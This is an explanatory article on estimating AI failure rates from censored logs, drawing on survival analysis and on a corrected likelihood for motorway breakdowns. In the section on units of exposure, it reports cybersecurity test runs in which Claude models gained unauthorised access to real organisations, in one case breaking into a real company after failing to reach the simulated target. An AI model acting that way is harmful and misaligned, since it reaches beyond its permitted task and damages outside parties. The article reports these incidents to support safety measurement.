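# Estimating how often AI systems fail when most have not failed yet: censored likelihood and sample size

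## Failure rates when most systems have not failed

A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use, such as crashes per million miles or dangerous answers per million queries. It is simple to estimate when failures are plentiful, but harder when nearly everything under observation still works, because most records then give only a length of time without failure. Statisticians call the study of this problem survival analysis, and engineers call it reliability analysis. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reliability methods began with nineteenth-century insurers, who needed to set profitable rates for insuring ships and lives.

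Most AI systems now in service have no recorded serious failure, so an operator who wants to estimate how often they fail has a log of almost entirely uneventful use. NIST calls this difficulty a paradox, because the more reliable a product is, the harder it is to collect the failures needed to prove its reliability. Traffic engineers face a similar problem, since a motorway can run for weeks between breakdowns, which are sudden collapses in the flow of vehicles. They have an estimator for such records and published minimums for the number of breakdowns it requires. Before judging whether the estimator and the minimums suit AI, it helps to know what any method can estimate from a log with so few failures.

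### An invented log

Suppose a company deploys 1,000 copies of an AI system, one per customer, at a steady pace over a little less than ten months, and then stops recording. Some copies have run for the whole period and some for only a few days. Together they have run for 400 system-years, where a system-year is one system in service for one year. Eight copies have failed, at ages of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 4.5, 5 and 7 months. The other 992 were still running without a failure when recording stopped.

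A failure here means an event in the use of the system that meets a definition of serious harm or error written in advance. The textbook chapter *Statistical Methods in Survival Analysis* calls for an unambiguous definition and notes that failure is easier to define for light bulbs than for socks. It is also much harder to define for an AI system than for a light bulb.

Exposure is the amount of use during which a failure could have happened and been recorded, which here is the 400 system-years. For another product, the natural unit might be miles, hours or single uses.

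Each of the 992 unfailed systems has a right-censored record, one that ends before any failure. A copy that has run for four months without failing has a time to failure of more than four months, with no known upper limit, so its record still gives partial information. A data set is called heavily censored when only a small fraction of its items have failed, and this one is an extreme case, with failures in 0.8% of its records. In NIST's *A Weibull maximum likelihood estimation example*, by contrast, ten of the twenty units failed and the other ten were taken off the test unfailed at 500 hours.

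For simplicity, each record in the invented log stops at the first failure. A real operator would probably patch the system and put it back into service. Repeated failures of a repaired system need a separate analysis, and NIST reserves the terms "failure rate" and "hazard rate" for first failures among units that nobody repairs.

### Two tempting answers

The share of systems that have failed so far, 8 out of 1,000 or 0.8%, correctly describes the log but is close to useless as a measure of how often the systems fail, because it leaves out how long they ran. If the same 1,000 systems had accumulated 2,000 system-years with eight failures, the share would still be 0.8%, though the systems would have failed only a fifth as often per year of use. The share also cannot fall while the same fleet stays in service. Any of the other 992 systems could still fail next month, and a fleet that looks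 excellent at five months may look ordinary at five years with no change in the underlying rate.

Another mistake is to use only the systems with a recorded failure time, which overestimates the failure rate because it ignores the time the other systems ran without failing. The eight failure times add up to 24 months, so the mean time to failure would be three months, or four failures per system-year. At that rate, 400 system-years of use would produce about 1,600 failures on average, but the log has only eight.

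The error comes from the length of the log. No system had been in service for ten months, so the log could not contain a failure time that long, whatever the true rate. If systems enter service at a steady pace and rarely fail, the recorded failure times will average a little over three months whether the systems typically last fifty years or five hundred. The three-month figure therefore reflects when the company started and stopped recording. *Statistical Methods in Survival Analysis* rejects this approach as invalid because it discards the items that lasted longest and so gives too pessimistic a result. The chapter also considers waiting until everything has failed, which is statistically sound but far too slow. The remaining option is to keep the censored records and give each one its proper weight in the calculation.

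### The constant-rate estimate

Estimating a failure rate when most systems have not failed requires a model of how failures arrive, and the simplest one has a constant hazard. The hazard is the failure rate at a given age among systems that have not yet failed, so the hazard at six months excludes systems that failed earlier. If the hazard is the same at every age, a single number r, in failures per system-year, describes the whole process.

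Under that assumption, a system has probability e^(−rc) of running for a time c without failing. If a system has not failed when observation ends at time c, its record is right-censored and contributes this probability to the likelihood. A system that fails at time t must first survive to t, with probability e^(−rt), and then fail at that moment, at rate r, so it contributes r × e^(−rt).

If the systems fail independently, the contributions multiply. With d failures there are d factors of r, and the exponents add up to the total exposure T, counting failed and unfailed systems alike:

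L(r) = r^d × e^(−rT)

This is the likelihood: the probability of the observed log, read as a function of the unknown rate. (For exact failure times it is strictly a probability density, which makes no difference to what follows.) The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of r that makes it largest. Taking logarithms gives d ln r − rT. The slope of that expression is d/r − T, which is zero when

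r = d / T

The second derivative, −d/r², is negative, so the point is a maximum. For the invented log, the estimate is 8/400 = 0.02, or 2 failures per 100 system-years. The rate calculated from the failed systems alone is 200 times as high.

*Reduction Techniques for Survival Analysis* (Piller, Orsini and colleagues, 2025) describes the expected number of events as the hazard multiplied by the time at risk. The estimate is the rate at which the expected number equals the observed one. One could arguably write down this formula without any theory, but the derivation lists the assumptions that make the simple division right and provides a way to compare other rates with the estimate. The peak of the likelihood is fairly broad. Compared with a rate of 2 per 100 system-years, a rate of 1 per 100 makes this log about five times less probable, and a rate of 4 per 100 makes it about twelve times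 less probable. A rate of 4 per system-year, the answer from averaging the failed systems, makes it about 10^673 times less probable.

The estimate depends only on d and T, not on the eight individual failure times. Under a constant hazard, 1,000 systems watched for an average of 0.4 years therefore provide exactly as much information about the failure rate as 40 systems watched for ten years each, if both groups produce eight failures. This is convenient, but it relies heavily on the hazard being constant. The estimated rate implies a mean time to failure of 50 years, although no copy has yet run for ten months. That figure is just the reciprocal of the rate. Using it as a forecast would require evidence that the hazard stays constant for decades, which the log does not contain.

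Censoring must also be unrelated to the risk of failure. Monod, Micheli and Bhatt (2025), in *NeuralSurv*, state the usual version of this condition, which is that, given the measured features of a case, the time at which observation stops is independent of the time at which the event would occur. Closing the log on a fixed date meets the condition. It does not hold if a customer switches the system off because its answers have started to look odd, since the record then ends just when a failure has become more likely. This is called informative censoring, and here it would make the estimated rate too low.

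### When the hazard changes with age

A crude check on the constant hazard is to split the log by system age and divide failures by system-years in each part. In their first three months, the systems had five failures in about 211 system-years, or 2.4 per 100 system-years. At later ages, they had three in about 189, or 1.6 per 100. The hazard might be falling, but the difference might equally be chance, since moving one failure from the early period to the later one would make the rates almost equal. NIST notes that a series of constant rates, one for each week or month, can approximate any hazard curve. But each rate has to be estimated from failures in its own period, and eight failures are too few to support many periods. The handbook also describes the "bathtub" curve of many mechanical and electronic products, with a high early failure rate, a long flat stretch and a final rise as parts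 wear out. The flat stretch is the standard justification for assuming a constant hazard in hardware. Because it is an empirical finding about hardware, the same assumption for AI systems needs separate evidence.

The Weibull distribution adds one parameter to let the hazard change smoothly with age. The probability of surviving to age t is e^(−(t/a)^k), where a sets the time scale and k is the shape. A shape below 1 means that the hazard falls with age, as it would if the worst faults caused failures early. A shape above 1 means that it rises, and a shape of exactly 1 gives the constant-rate model. NIST gives the example of a fuel pump with a shape of 1.5 and a time scale of 8,000 hours. At 800 hours of use a year, about 30% of such pumps fail within five years. Fitting the Weibull to a censored log uses survival probabilities for the unfailed systems and densities for the failed ones, as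 before, but a computer has to search for the maximum of the likelihood because no formula gives it directly. For the invented log, the estimated shape is about 1.03, with a standard error of roughly 0.3 and an approximate 95% interval from 0.4 to 1.7. The data therefore fit a constant hazard very well, but they are also consistent with a hazard that falls steeply or one that rises.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which goes back to a 1958 paper by Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, does not assume that failure times follow any particular distribution. It is a step curve showing the share of systems still free of failure at each age. *Kaplan-Meier Estimator*, an online text, explains how to build the curve by multiplying survival probabilities from one failure time to the next. At the age of half a month, about 948 systems in the invented log are still under observation. One fails, so the curve drops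 from 1 to 947/948. At seven months only about 271 remain, because most copies entered service too recently to have reached that age, and one failure lowers the curve more than three times as far. After all eight steps the curve stands at about 98.6%, so about 1.4% of systems fail by the age of seven months, compared with 0.8% in the raw count and the 1.2% predicted by a constant rate of 2 per 100 system-years. The estimate is fairly close to the constant-rate prediction, but more than a quarter of the total drop comes from the one failure at seven months. The curve ends at the oldest record because Kaplan-Meier makes no assumption about the shape of the hazard and so cannot extrapolate.

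### What might carry over from traffic

The likelihood is the best candidate to carry over to AI systems, because its form does not depend on what is failing. Each record contributes the probability of surviving to the point where the record ends, multiplied by the hazard at that point if it ended in a failure. Monod and colleagues use the same form with a neural network supplying part of the hazard. Traffic engineers replace time with the flow of vehicles, so a period of heavy traffic without a breakdown becomes a censored record. The same form can be applied to AI logs, but it is less certain that an AI system has a measured load that, like traffic flow, makes failure more likely as it grows.

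The published minimum counts of breakdowns are more doubtful. Such a minimum depends on the distribution being fitted, the quantity being estimated and how much error the user will tolerate. A minimum that suits traffic engineers estimating road capacity could be higher than necessary for an AI operator who wants one constant rate, or far too low for one who wants to know how the hazard changes over several years. In the invented log, eight failures gave a usable first estimate of the rate but almost no information about the shape.

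Any such minimum reflects a more general rule that precision depends on the number of failures rather than the number of records. According to NIST's handbook, the width of the confidence interval tends to shrink with the square root of the number of failures, and more units or a longer test can't substitute for them. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many failures. The handbook gives the example that a test in which 5 units out of 10 fail provides more information than one in which 2 out of 1,000 do. This is true of precision relative to the rate itself, because after two failures the true rate could easily be half the estimate or double it. The larger test is still better evidence that the rate is low. More use brings more failures, but at 2 per 100 system-years the company needs another 50 system-years on average for each one. The rule also assumes that the failures are independent.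 All 1,000 copies run the same model, so if a single fault in it caused all eight failures, they count as something closer to one.

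## How traffic engineers estimate the probability of a breakdown

Most traffic breakdowns, in which free flow gives way to a queue, start at a bottleneck, such as a steep climb, an on-ramp or a place where two lanes merge into one. Breakdowns at the same bottleneck occur at widely different flows. At a merge, for example, a few drivers who fail to merge and stop can be enough to start a queue. Engineers traditionally gave each bottleneck a single capacity, the largest number of vehicles per hour it could carry. This doesn't account for the variation, because it implies that traffic breaks down whenever the flow exceeds the capacity and at no other time.

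Many researchers therefore treat capacity as random. In each short interval, usually 3 to 15 minutes, the bottleneck has a capacity C that nobody knows in advance, and traffic breaks down if the flow q exceeds it. The probability that C is below q, written F(q), is thus the probability of a breakdown in an interval with flow q. Engineers estimate this curve. They leave out congested intervals because they want the capacity before a breakdown, and the bottleneck passes fewer vehicles once a queue has formed.

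The remaining log consists of free-flow intervals, nearly all followed by more free flow. In *A Stochastic Approach for Freeway Performance Estimation*, Brilon and Geistefeldt (2007) call an interval "censored" if traffic keeps moving in the next one, because its capacity must have been higher than the observed flow by some unknown amount. The same reasoning applies to a copy of the AI system that has run for four months without failing. If the average speed drops below a threshold in the next interval, they call the interval "uncensored" and regard its flow as "a realization of the capacity", a step that is later disputed.

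### Flow in place of time

Brilon, Geistefeldt and Regler had set out the parallel with survival analysis in a 2005 conference paper, *Reliability of Freeway Traffic Flow*.

| Survival analysis | Capacity analysis |
|---|---|
| Time | Flow of vehicles |
| Lifetime | Capacity |
| Failure at time t | Breakdown at flow q |
| Lifetime longer than the period of observation | Capacity greater than the traffic demand |

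With these substitutions, engineers could take over the standard likelihood for censored lifetimes. Let d be 1 for an interval that leads to a breakdown and 0 for any other, and let f be the probability density of capacity, which is the slope of F. The likelihood is the product, over all intervals, of

f(q)^d × (1 − F(q))^(1−d)

Each interval contributes a term to the likelihood. If no breakdown follows, the term is the probability that capacity was above the interval's flow. If a breakdown follows, it is the density of capacity at that flow. The likelihood for the invented log has the same form.

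Engineers usually assume that capacity has a Weibull distribution, so that F(q) = 1 − e^(−(q/a)^k), and use a computer to find the scale a and shape k that maximise the likelihood. Here the shape describes how steeply the risk of a breakdown rises with flow, rather than ageing.

The likelihood formula spread widely. Wu (2004), in *Determination of Stochastic Bottlenecks Capacity on Freeways and Estimation of Congestion Probabilities*, gives an early version and credits it to Minderhoud and colleagues (1998). The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) recommends both this formula and the Kaplan-Meier estimate in *Decision Support Framework and Parameters for Dynamic Part-Time Shoulder Use*, its guidance to road agencies on when to open the hard shoulder to traffic. The two methods tend to agree. Mamdoohi, Saffarzadeh and Shojaat (2015), in *Capacity drop estimation based on stochastic approach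 applied to Tehran-Karaj freeway*, applied both to 11,600 records and found the results consistent, which seems reassuring.

### What a breakdown reveals about capacity

Igor Mikolasek, of the Transport Research Centre in Brno, thinks that both methods are wrong for traffic and give similar results because they share a mistake. *Stochastic highway capacity* (Mikolasek, 2025) rebuilds the likelihood from the probability of each record.

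Take an interval with a flow of 80 cars in three minutes. If traffic stays free, capacity was above 80, which has probability 1 − F(80), and the old formula has this part right. If traffic breaks down, capacity was below 80. It might have been 79 or 55, and the detector cannot distinguish these cases, because it measures only the flow that arrived. The probability of the record is therefore the probability of every capacity below 80 taken together, which is F(80). The old formula uses f(80) instead, as if someone had measured the capacity and found it to be exactly 80. Replacing the density with the cumulative probability gives the corrected likelihood, the product over all intervals of

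F(q)^d × (1 − F(q))^(1−d)

Mikolasek compares the problem to testing the strength of a material. A laboratory normally raises the load on a specimen until it snaps. The load at that moment is the specimen's strength, so a probability density is appropriate. If the laboratory struck each specimen once with a known force, it would learn only whether the strength was above or below that force. Traffic is like the second test, because the flow in each interval is whatever the drivers happen to produce.

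The old likelihood multiplies over separate short intervals and so gives each its own independent capacity. This rules out a possible defence of the density, which is that capacity stays fixed while flow climbs steadily through a rush hour, so the breakdown comes just as flow reaches capacity. Under that assumption, a whole rush hour would be one specimen under a rising load and would count as one record.

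Some earlier literature comes close to the same point. *Modeling Reliability in Freeway Networks* (Wu and Geistefeldt, 2014) states that capacity "cannot be directly obtained from field measurements" and that the flow must have exceeded it by the time traffic is congested. A few lines later, it describes the uncensored data as directly observable capacities. The FHWA guidance also states that capacity "can be measured directly" in the interval before a breakdown.

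For a Weibull distribution with shape k, the old formula should make the estimated risk rise too steeply with flow. Where breakdowns are improbable, the density is close to k × F(q)/q, so the old likelihood is roughly the corrected one multiplied by k/q for each breakdown. The data fix the flows, so dividing by q does not change which parameters maximize the likelihood. The extra factor of k, however, favors a larger shape, and so a steeper curve, whether or not it fits the records better. More data does not correct this, because each breakdown adds another factor of k.

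### The Czech work zone

Mikolasek compared the methods on records from the D5 motorway between Pilsen and Prague, where roadworks forced two lanes into one. In autumn 2016 a detector about 100 metres before the merge recorded 19 days of traffic without speed control. Mikolasek counted vehicles longer than nine metres as two cars and totalled the flow over three-minute intervals, with a new interval starting every minute. Mikolasek defined a breakdown as a three-minute average speed below 40 km/h. Each breakdown supplied one flow record, normally from the three minutes before the first slow minute. After a breakdown, the log resumed once the five-minute average speed had passed 70 km/h.

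Without the congested, inconclusive and very quiet periods, the log has 7,447 records, of which 52 led to a breakdown. That is 0.7%, close to the 0.8% of systems that failed in the invented AI log.

Because the intervals overlap, a car can appear in three records, but the likelihood multiplies the records as if they were independent. Correlated flows are not a problem by themselves, because the likelihood concerns only whether traffic breaks down given the flow. A problem could arise if neighbouring records share something else that affects the risk, such as a rain shower. The overlap also changes the meaning of F, which in these data is the probability of a breakdown in the next minute, given the flow over the past three minutes.

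### Why the Kaplan-Meier estimate fails here

The Kaplan-Meier estimate of capacity starts at the lowest flow with a breakdown and works upwards. At each flow with a breakdown, it divides the number of breakdowns by the number of records with that flow or a higher one, and lowers the survival curve by that share. Wu reproduces a small example with eight intervals, four of which led to breakdowns, at 3,500, 4,100, 4,300 and 4,600 vehicles per hour. Six intervals had a flow of at least 3,500, so the curve first drops to 5/6. Only one interval reached 4,600, and it led to a breakdown, so the curve falls to zero and makes a breakdown at that flow appear certain.

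The method counts the systems at risk correctly when it is applied to ages, because a system that fails at seven months was at risk throughout its third month and survived it. But a traffic interval with a flow of 80 cars starts at that level, without first passing through flows of 56, 57 and 58.

This makes a large difference in the Czech data. Two breakdowns followed flows of 56 cars in three minutes. Kaplan-Meier divides these two breakdowns by the 6,445 records with a flow of 56 or more, which gives 0.03%. Dividing by only the 298 records with a flow of exactly 56 would give 0.7%, which is too high because it picks out a flow that happened to have breakdowns and ignores neighbouring flows that had none. The next breakdown came at a flow of 60, so a better estimate divides by the 1,159 records with flows from 56 to 59. This gives about 0.17%, more than five times the Kaplan-Meier figure.

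An interval observed at 80 does not belong in the count of records at risk at 56, because it could not have produced a recorded breakdown at 56. Even if its capacity had been 50, the breakdown would have been logged at 80. This applies also to an interval that stayed free at 80, although its capacity was above 80 and therefore above 56. Kaplan-Meier would be valid if the detector recorded the capacity itself whenever traffic broke down, so its failure has the same cause as the error in the old likelihood.

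Mikolasek notes that the predicted total number of breakdowns is still about right, which makes the error hard to spot. If n records have a flow at least as high as that of some breakdown, the breakdown raises F by roughly 1/n for each of them, which adds about one to the predicted total. But the method spreads that one breakdown evenly over all the heavier traffic, so the curve is too low at light flows and too high at heavy ones, although its overall shape still looks plausible.

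An earlier paper, *New stochastic highway capacity estimation method* (Mikolasek, 2020), provides the clearest evidence that the fault lies in the method rather than a lack of data. Mikolasek applied Kaplan-Meier to breakdown counts calculated from a known capacity distribution, with no random scatter, so a sound method should have recovered the distribution almost perfectly. The share of censored records ranged from 5% to 99.9%, and the error was at least 25% on every measure.

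### How closely each curve fits

To compare the methods on the work-zone data, Mikolasek multiplied the number of records at each flow by the estimated F to get the expected number of breakdowns at that flow. Summing these from the lowest flow to the highest gives a predicted cumulative count to compare with the observed one. The error is the average relative difference between the two counts, weighted toward flows where more breakdowns are expected.

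| Method | Weibull scale | Weibull shape | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan-Meier | none | none | 30.5% |
| Old likelihood | 120.4 | 10.4 | 32.6% |
| Corrected likelihood | 146.4 | 6.75 | 5.9% |

The shape differs in the direction the calculation above predicts. While the risk of a breakdown is small, a 10% rise in flow multiplies it by about 1.9 with the corrected fit and about 2.7 with the old one.

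The three estimates differ at both ends of the curve. For the 1,159 records between 56 and 59, the corrected curve implies about two breakdowns, matching the two observed, while Kaplan-Meier and the old likelihood each imply a little over half a breakdown. The heaviest traffic, at 105 or more, supplied 18 records and three breakdowns. For those records, the corrected curve implies a little over two breakdowns, Kaplan-Meier a little over four, and the old likelihood between five and six. Three breakdowns are too few to be conclusive alone, but the pattern is as expected.

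Mikolasek measured the 5.9% error on the same 52 breakdowns used to fit the curve, so it shows that a two-parameter Weibull curve can follow these breakdowns closely, but not how well it would predict new ones. The comparison is still informative, because the other two methods used the same data and had errors five times as large. Mikolasek found the same pattern in a second set of records, collected under speed control. Measuring how far a fitted curve is from the truth requires data with a known capacity distribution. *Reliability of stochastic capacity estimates* (Mikolasek, 2026) simulates such data from the same 7,447 flows, and the published minimum counts of breakdowns come from that simulation.

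Wrong records can bias the estimate even when the likelihood is correct. Some queues at the Czech merge may have formed past the detector, inside the single-lane section, and grown back to it. The log would then record each of these breakdowns at whatever flow was passing when the queue arrived, most often an ordinary one. This would raise the apparent risk in light traffic and make the fitted curve too flat, so the true shape parameter could be somewhat higher than 6.75.

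### How settled the correction is

The Mikolasek paper of 2020 rejected both maximum likelihood and Kaplan-Meier for traffic because they assume a subject with a history of lower flows. It proposed using least squares to choose the Weibull parameters that bring the predicted cumulative count of breakdowns as close as possible to the observed one. The 2025 paper withdraws only the objection to maximum likelihood, which it finds suitable provided that the likelihood describes what the detector records. The two approaches give similar answers, with a scale of 149.7 and a shape of 6.55 from the 2020 method. Since both used recordings from the same 2016 trial, their agreement is only a modest check on the corrected likelihood.

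The criticized engineers do not seem to have published a reply. The closest thing to a defence is an earlier paper, *A Comparative Assessment of Stochastic Capacity Estimation Methods* (Geistefeldt and Brilon, 2009), which compared models for censored data with direct estimation. Direct estimation groups similar flows and estimates the probability of a breakdown for each group. The paper found that the censored-data models performed better, particularly in the consistency of the estimated curves. This gives the engineers' method some support, because direct estimation treats each interval as a pass or a fail, much as the corrected likelihood does. But when breakdowns are rare, separate estimates for small groups vary erratically. The corrected likelihood avoids this by fitting one smooth curve to all the records, and the 2009 comparison was published too early to include it.

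It is less clear how the mistake arose. Mikolasek attributes the formula to the 2005 paper by Brilon and colleagues, and speculates that they overlooked the error because the results matched Kaplan-Meier, or that they altered a correct formula to make them match. Such an alteration seems unlikely, since Wu had published the formula a year earlier and traced it to 1998. The formula is the ordinary likelihood for censored lifetimes, and probably came into traffic engineering with the analogy.

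The main argument for the correction is the derivation, which needs no data. If the log records only whether the flow exceeded capacity, the probability of a breakdown record is F, not f. Published shape parameters should therefore be rechecked. Wu and Geistefeldt report typical values between 10 and 20 and use 13, an average that earlier work had recommended for all types of freeway. With a shape of 13, a 10% rise in flow would multiply a small risk by about 3.5. Part of the gap between 13 and 6.75 may be real, because the roads and interval lengths differ, but on the Czech data, changing only the formula lowered the shape from 10.4 to 6.75.

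### A pass/fail regression

The corrected likelihood is a familiar object outside traffic engineering. Each record has a known input, the flow, and an outcome of pass or fail, and the model gives the probability of failing at each input. That is a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, of the same family as logistic regression. For the Weibull distribution, 1 − F(q) = e^(−(q/a)^k). Taking the logarithm, changing the sign and taking the logarithm again gives

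ln(−ln(1 − F(q))) = k ln q − k ln a

The right-hand side is a straight line in the logarithm of the flow, with slope k. Statisticians call the transformation on the left the complementary log-log link, and standard statistical software can fit the model with one line of code. For the Czech work zone, the slope is 6.75 and the intercept is about −33.7. Other influences on the risk, such as the weather, can be added as further terms on the right. Mikolasek names adding such variables as the next step for research.

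The line also connects the risk at a given flow to the failure rates of the previous section. At 74 cars in three minutes, the Czech fit gives a breakdown probability of about 1% per minute. If the flow stayed at that level, the hazard would be constant, and the mean time to a breakdown would be about 100 minutes. The median would be lower, about 69 minutes, because a few long waits raise the mean.

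These records are only loosely "right-censored". A free-flow interval puts a lower limit on capacity and a breakdown puts an upper limit on it, but no record gives the exact capacity. Mikolasek suggests that the "uncensored" records could be called left-censored. Statisticians use the term "current-status data" when every record is censored on one side or the other. Such data have a distribution-free estimate, which takes the share of breakdowns at each flow and merges neighbouring flows wherever that share would otherwise fall as traffic grows. An engineer who distrusts the Weibull curve can use this estimate instead of Kaplan-Meier.

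For a regression, the log has no missing values because every flow and outcome is known. But fitting the regression requires the flows from the 7,395 records without a breakdown as well as the 52 with one.

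## Preparing the log: what counts as a failure, as use, and as the end of a record

Motorway detectors record speed and flow continuously, so traffic engineers can identify breakdowns afterwards by applying a speed threshold. No such instrument measures harm from AI systems, so their operators have to decide which events are failures, which use could have produced one, and when each record starts and stops. These decisions can matter more than the choice of estimator. With eight failures, chance leaves the rate uncertain by a factor of about two, but a carelessly chosen denominator or an untested failure detector can shift the estimate by a factor of ten.

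### Defining a failure

The operator should write the definition of a failure before anyone searches the log, because people who have seen the count can adjust the definition to suit it. The definition needs to specify the event, a severity threshold, and how closely the AI system must be involved.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, for example, requires companies to report a crash if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash was serious enough. A crash is serious enough if it involves a death, a trip to hospital, an air-bag deployment, a tow-away, an injured pedestrian or a certain amount of property damage. The threshold is higher for driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive human, and property damage or a tow-away alone is not enough. The 30-second window avoids disputes about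 whether the system was in use, since a crash still counts if the system handed back control two seconds before impact. The order doesn't require proof that the system caused the crash, so the count is fairly reproducible, but it includes crashes that were entirely another driver's fault.

The rule for involvement is harder to apply to medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 such reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. About 91% were classified as malfunctions and only two as deaths, and the written accounts of both deaths indicated that the device was not involved. An analyst who relied on the classification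 alone would therefore count two device-related deaths instead of none.

Counting malfunctions that could have caused harm provides more data when failures are scarce. But someone has to judge whether each malfunction could cause harm if it happened again, and the result is a rate of dangerous malfunctions, which may be many times the rate of injuries. It seems best to record near misses under a separate code. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, goes further and collects any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). An archive loses little by including a doubtful case, but adding two unfounded allegations to a log of eight real failures would raise the estimated failure rate by a quarter.

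A change in the reporting threshold can look like a change in safety. In June 2025, NHTSA added a property-damage threshold for less severe crashes. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, gives the example of another vehicle hitting a self-driving car and causing less than $1,000 of damage, with no other serious consequence. The company had to report that crash under the old rules but not under the new ones. A fall in reported crashes after that month is therefore partly due to the new threshold.

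Traffic engineers can avoid this problem by changing their threshold from 40 to 50 km/h and rerunning the whole log. An AI operator can do the same only if it has kept the transcripts, or at least a severity grade for each event instead of a yes or no. Being able to rerun the log matters most for very rare events. OpenAI warns that conversations suggesting psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the numbers it reports.

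### The unit and the clock

The unit is whatever can fail, such as a single use, a session or a deployed system. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models had attempted cybersecurity exercises. The company, quoted in Willison (2026), reported three incidents of unauthorised access to real organisations, involving six runs. That is 4.3 failed runs per 100,000, or 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, after the model failed to reach its simulated target and found a real company online. The number of failed runs better measures how often an exercise goes wrong. For judging the precision of that estimate, three is a better count than six, because the four runs were near repetitions of one event.

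Public archives often use an even larger unit. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, counts a coordinated malware campaign as one record, however many people it affected.

For chatbots, the smallest convenient unit is one reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's rates of misbehaviour per 100,000 replies. For GPT-5.4, they were 3.7 for disallowed self-harm content and 4.6 for extremism. The rate per conversation also depends on how many replies each conversation has and whether the bad ones cluster. With ten replies in every conversation, 3.7 per 100,000 replies would mean 37 per 100,000 conversations if each bad reply were in a different conversation, and fewer if some were in the same one.

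Some failures also can't be seen in a single reply. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one test, the user asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. Whether confirming is dangerous depends on what was already in the cart. OpenAI similarly notes that signs of risk can be spread across several messages. The unit should therefore be at least as long as the longest failure that the definition covers. But a session with fifty replies has more chances to go wrong than one with two. The log should record each session's length so that the analysis can allow for this.

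The clock that measures each unit's exposure should track whatever makes failures accumulate. Suppose one customer sends a system 100 requests a day and another sends 10,000. After a month, each has contributed one system-month, but the second has given the system a hundred times as many chances to fail. If each request carries its own small risk, the failure rate per system-month will rise whenever busy customers join, even though the system hasn't changed. Calendar time is more suitable for problems that arise as time passes, such as outdated medical advice or a change in a website that an agent relies on. An operator often won't know in advance which kind of problem will dominate, so it should record both request counts and calendar time, along with the installation date and model version.

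### Counting the use that could have failed

Most use of a general-purpose system could not cause serious harm, and counting it makes the system appear safer than it is. Suppose an assistant handles 10 million requests, of which 20,000 ask about doses of medicine, and gives four dangerous answers about doses. The failure rate is 0.4 per million over all requests but 1 in 5,000 over requests about doses, which is 500 times as high. If the company then released a poetry feature that doubled total use, the rate over all requests would halve, although people asking about doses would be no safer.

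Traffic engineers likewise exclude congested intervals from their denominator, because a new breakdown cannot occur in them. Similarly, according to Anthropic, the roughly 141,000 transcripts in its review were those in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. Runs without a connection could not have led to a break-in, so adding a million of them would have lowered the rate without providing any evidence of safety.

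The operator should decide whether a use is high-stakes from the request and its setting, before looking at the result. If reviewers label a request "medical" only when they notice a harmful answer, the denominator includes every failure but omits many safe answers, so the estimated failure rate is too high. Classification errors can also leave out failures. Anthropic's search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident.

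Many official sources have no data on use. NHTSA does not require companies to submit the number of vehicles they operate or the miles those vehicles drive, and it warns that its crash counts are not adjusted for either. Babic and colleagues faced the same problem with medical devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the adverse events, but without data on use, nobody can tell whether those devices are worse, are used more, or are made by companies that report more diligently.

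Even a log with a careful denominator may cover the wrong use. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to measure misbehaviour and to test whether replaying old conversations through a new model could predict it. Their main analysis excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic through the programming interface (API) and the coding agent Codex. It also left out temporary chats, employees' use, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Some exclusions protect privacy and others reflect technical limits, and the researchers say their estimates best represent the remaining traffic. But an agent that issues refunds through the API, or deletes files from a company's server, can do more damage than a chatbot whose answers a person reads first. A separate experiment in the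 paper used about 120,000 Codex sessions, all from OpenAI staff.

The size of the resulting error depends on the share of use the log omits and the failure rate in that use, neither of which can be found from the log. If the log omitted 30% of use and the system failed five times as often there, the overall rate would be 2.2 times the measured one. Collecting ten times as many ordinary chats would make the measured rate more precise without reducing this error.

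### When a record starts

A record should start when a failure could first have reached the log, which may be long after the system went into service. Suppose a company begins logging when 300 copies of its system have already run for six months each, and it records nine failures over the next six months. The copies run for about 1,800 system-months during logging, which gives a rate of 5 failures per 1,000 system-months. Counting from installation doubles the exposure to about 3,600 system-months and halves the estimate to 2.5 per 1,000. The first six months do not belong in the calculation because any copy that failed and left service during them never entered the log.

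Statisticians call this late entry, or left truncation. A copy that enters the log at age u is there only because it survived to u, so its contribution to the likelihood has to be conditional on that. If S(t) is the probability of surviving to age t and h(t) is the hazard, a copy observed from age u to age t contributes

h(t)^d × S(t) / S(u)

where d is 1 if the record ends in a failure and 0 if not. With a constant hazard r, this becomes r^d × e^(−r(t−u)), and only the observed months count. In a Kaplan-Meier estimate, the copy joins the systems at risk at age u and not before. The 300 copies can therefore reveal a good deal about the second half-year of service and nothing about the first, when early faults would appear.

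A failure must not be the reason a record exists. If some customers install monitoring only after something has gone wrong, and the company logs both the customer and the incident, the log includes the failure but not the trouble-free use before it. Such a record should start after the incident, or the company can reconstruct the earlier use if it does so for all its customers, not only those that had incidents.

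### When a record ends

Each record ends at a failure, at the closing date of the log, or when observation stops for some other reason, such as a withdrawal or a model update. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), each device's record runs from FDA authorisation to recall or to 31 August 2024.

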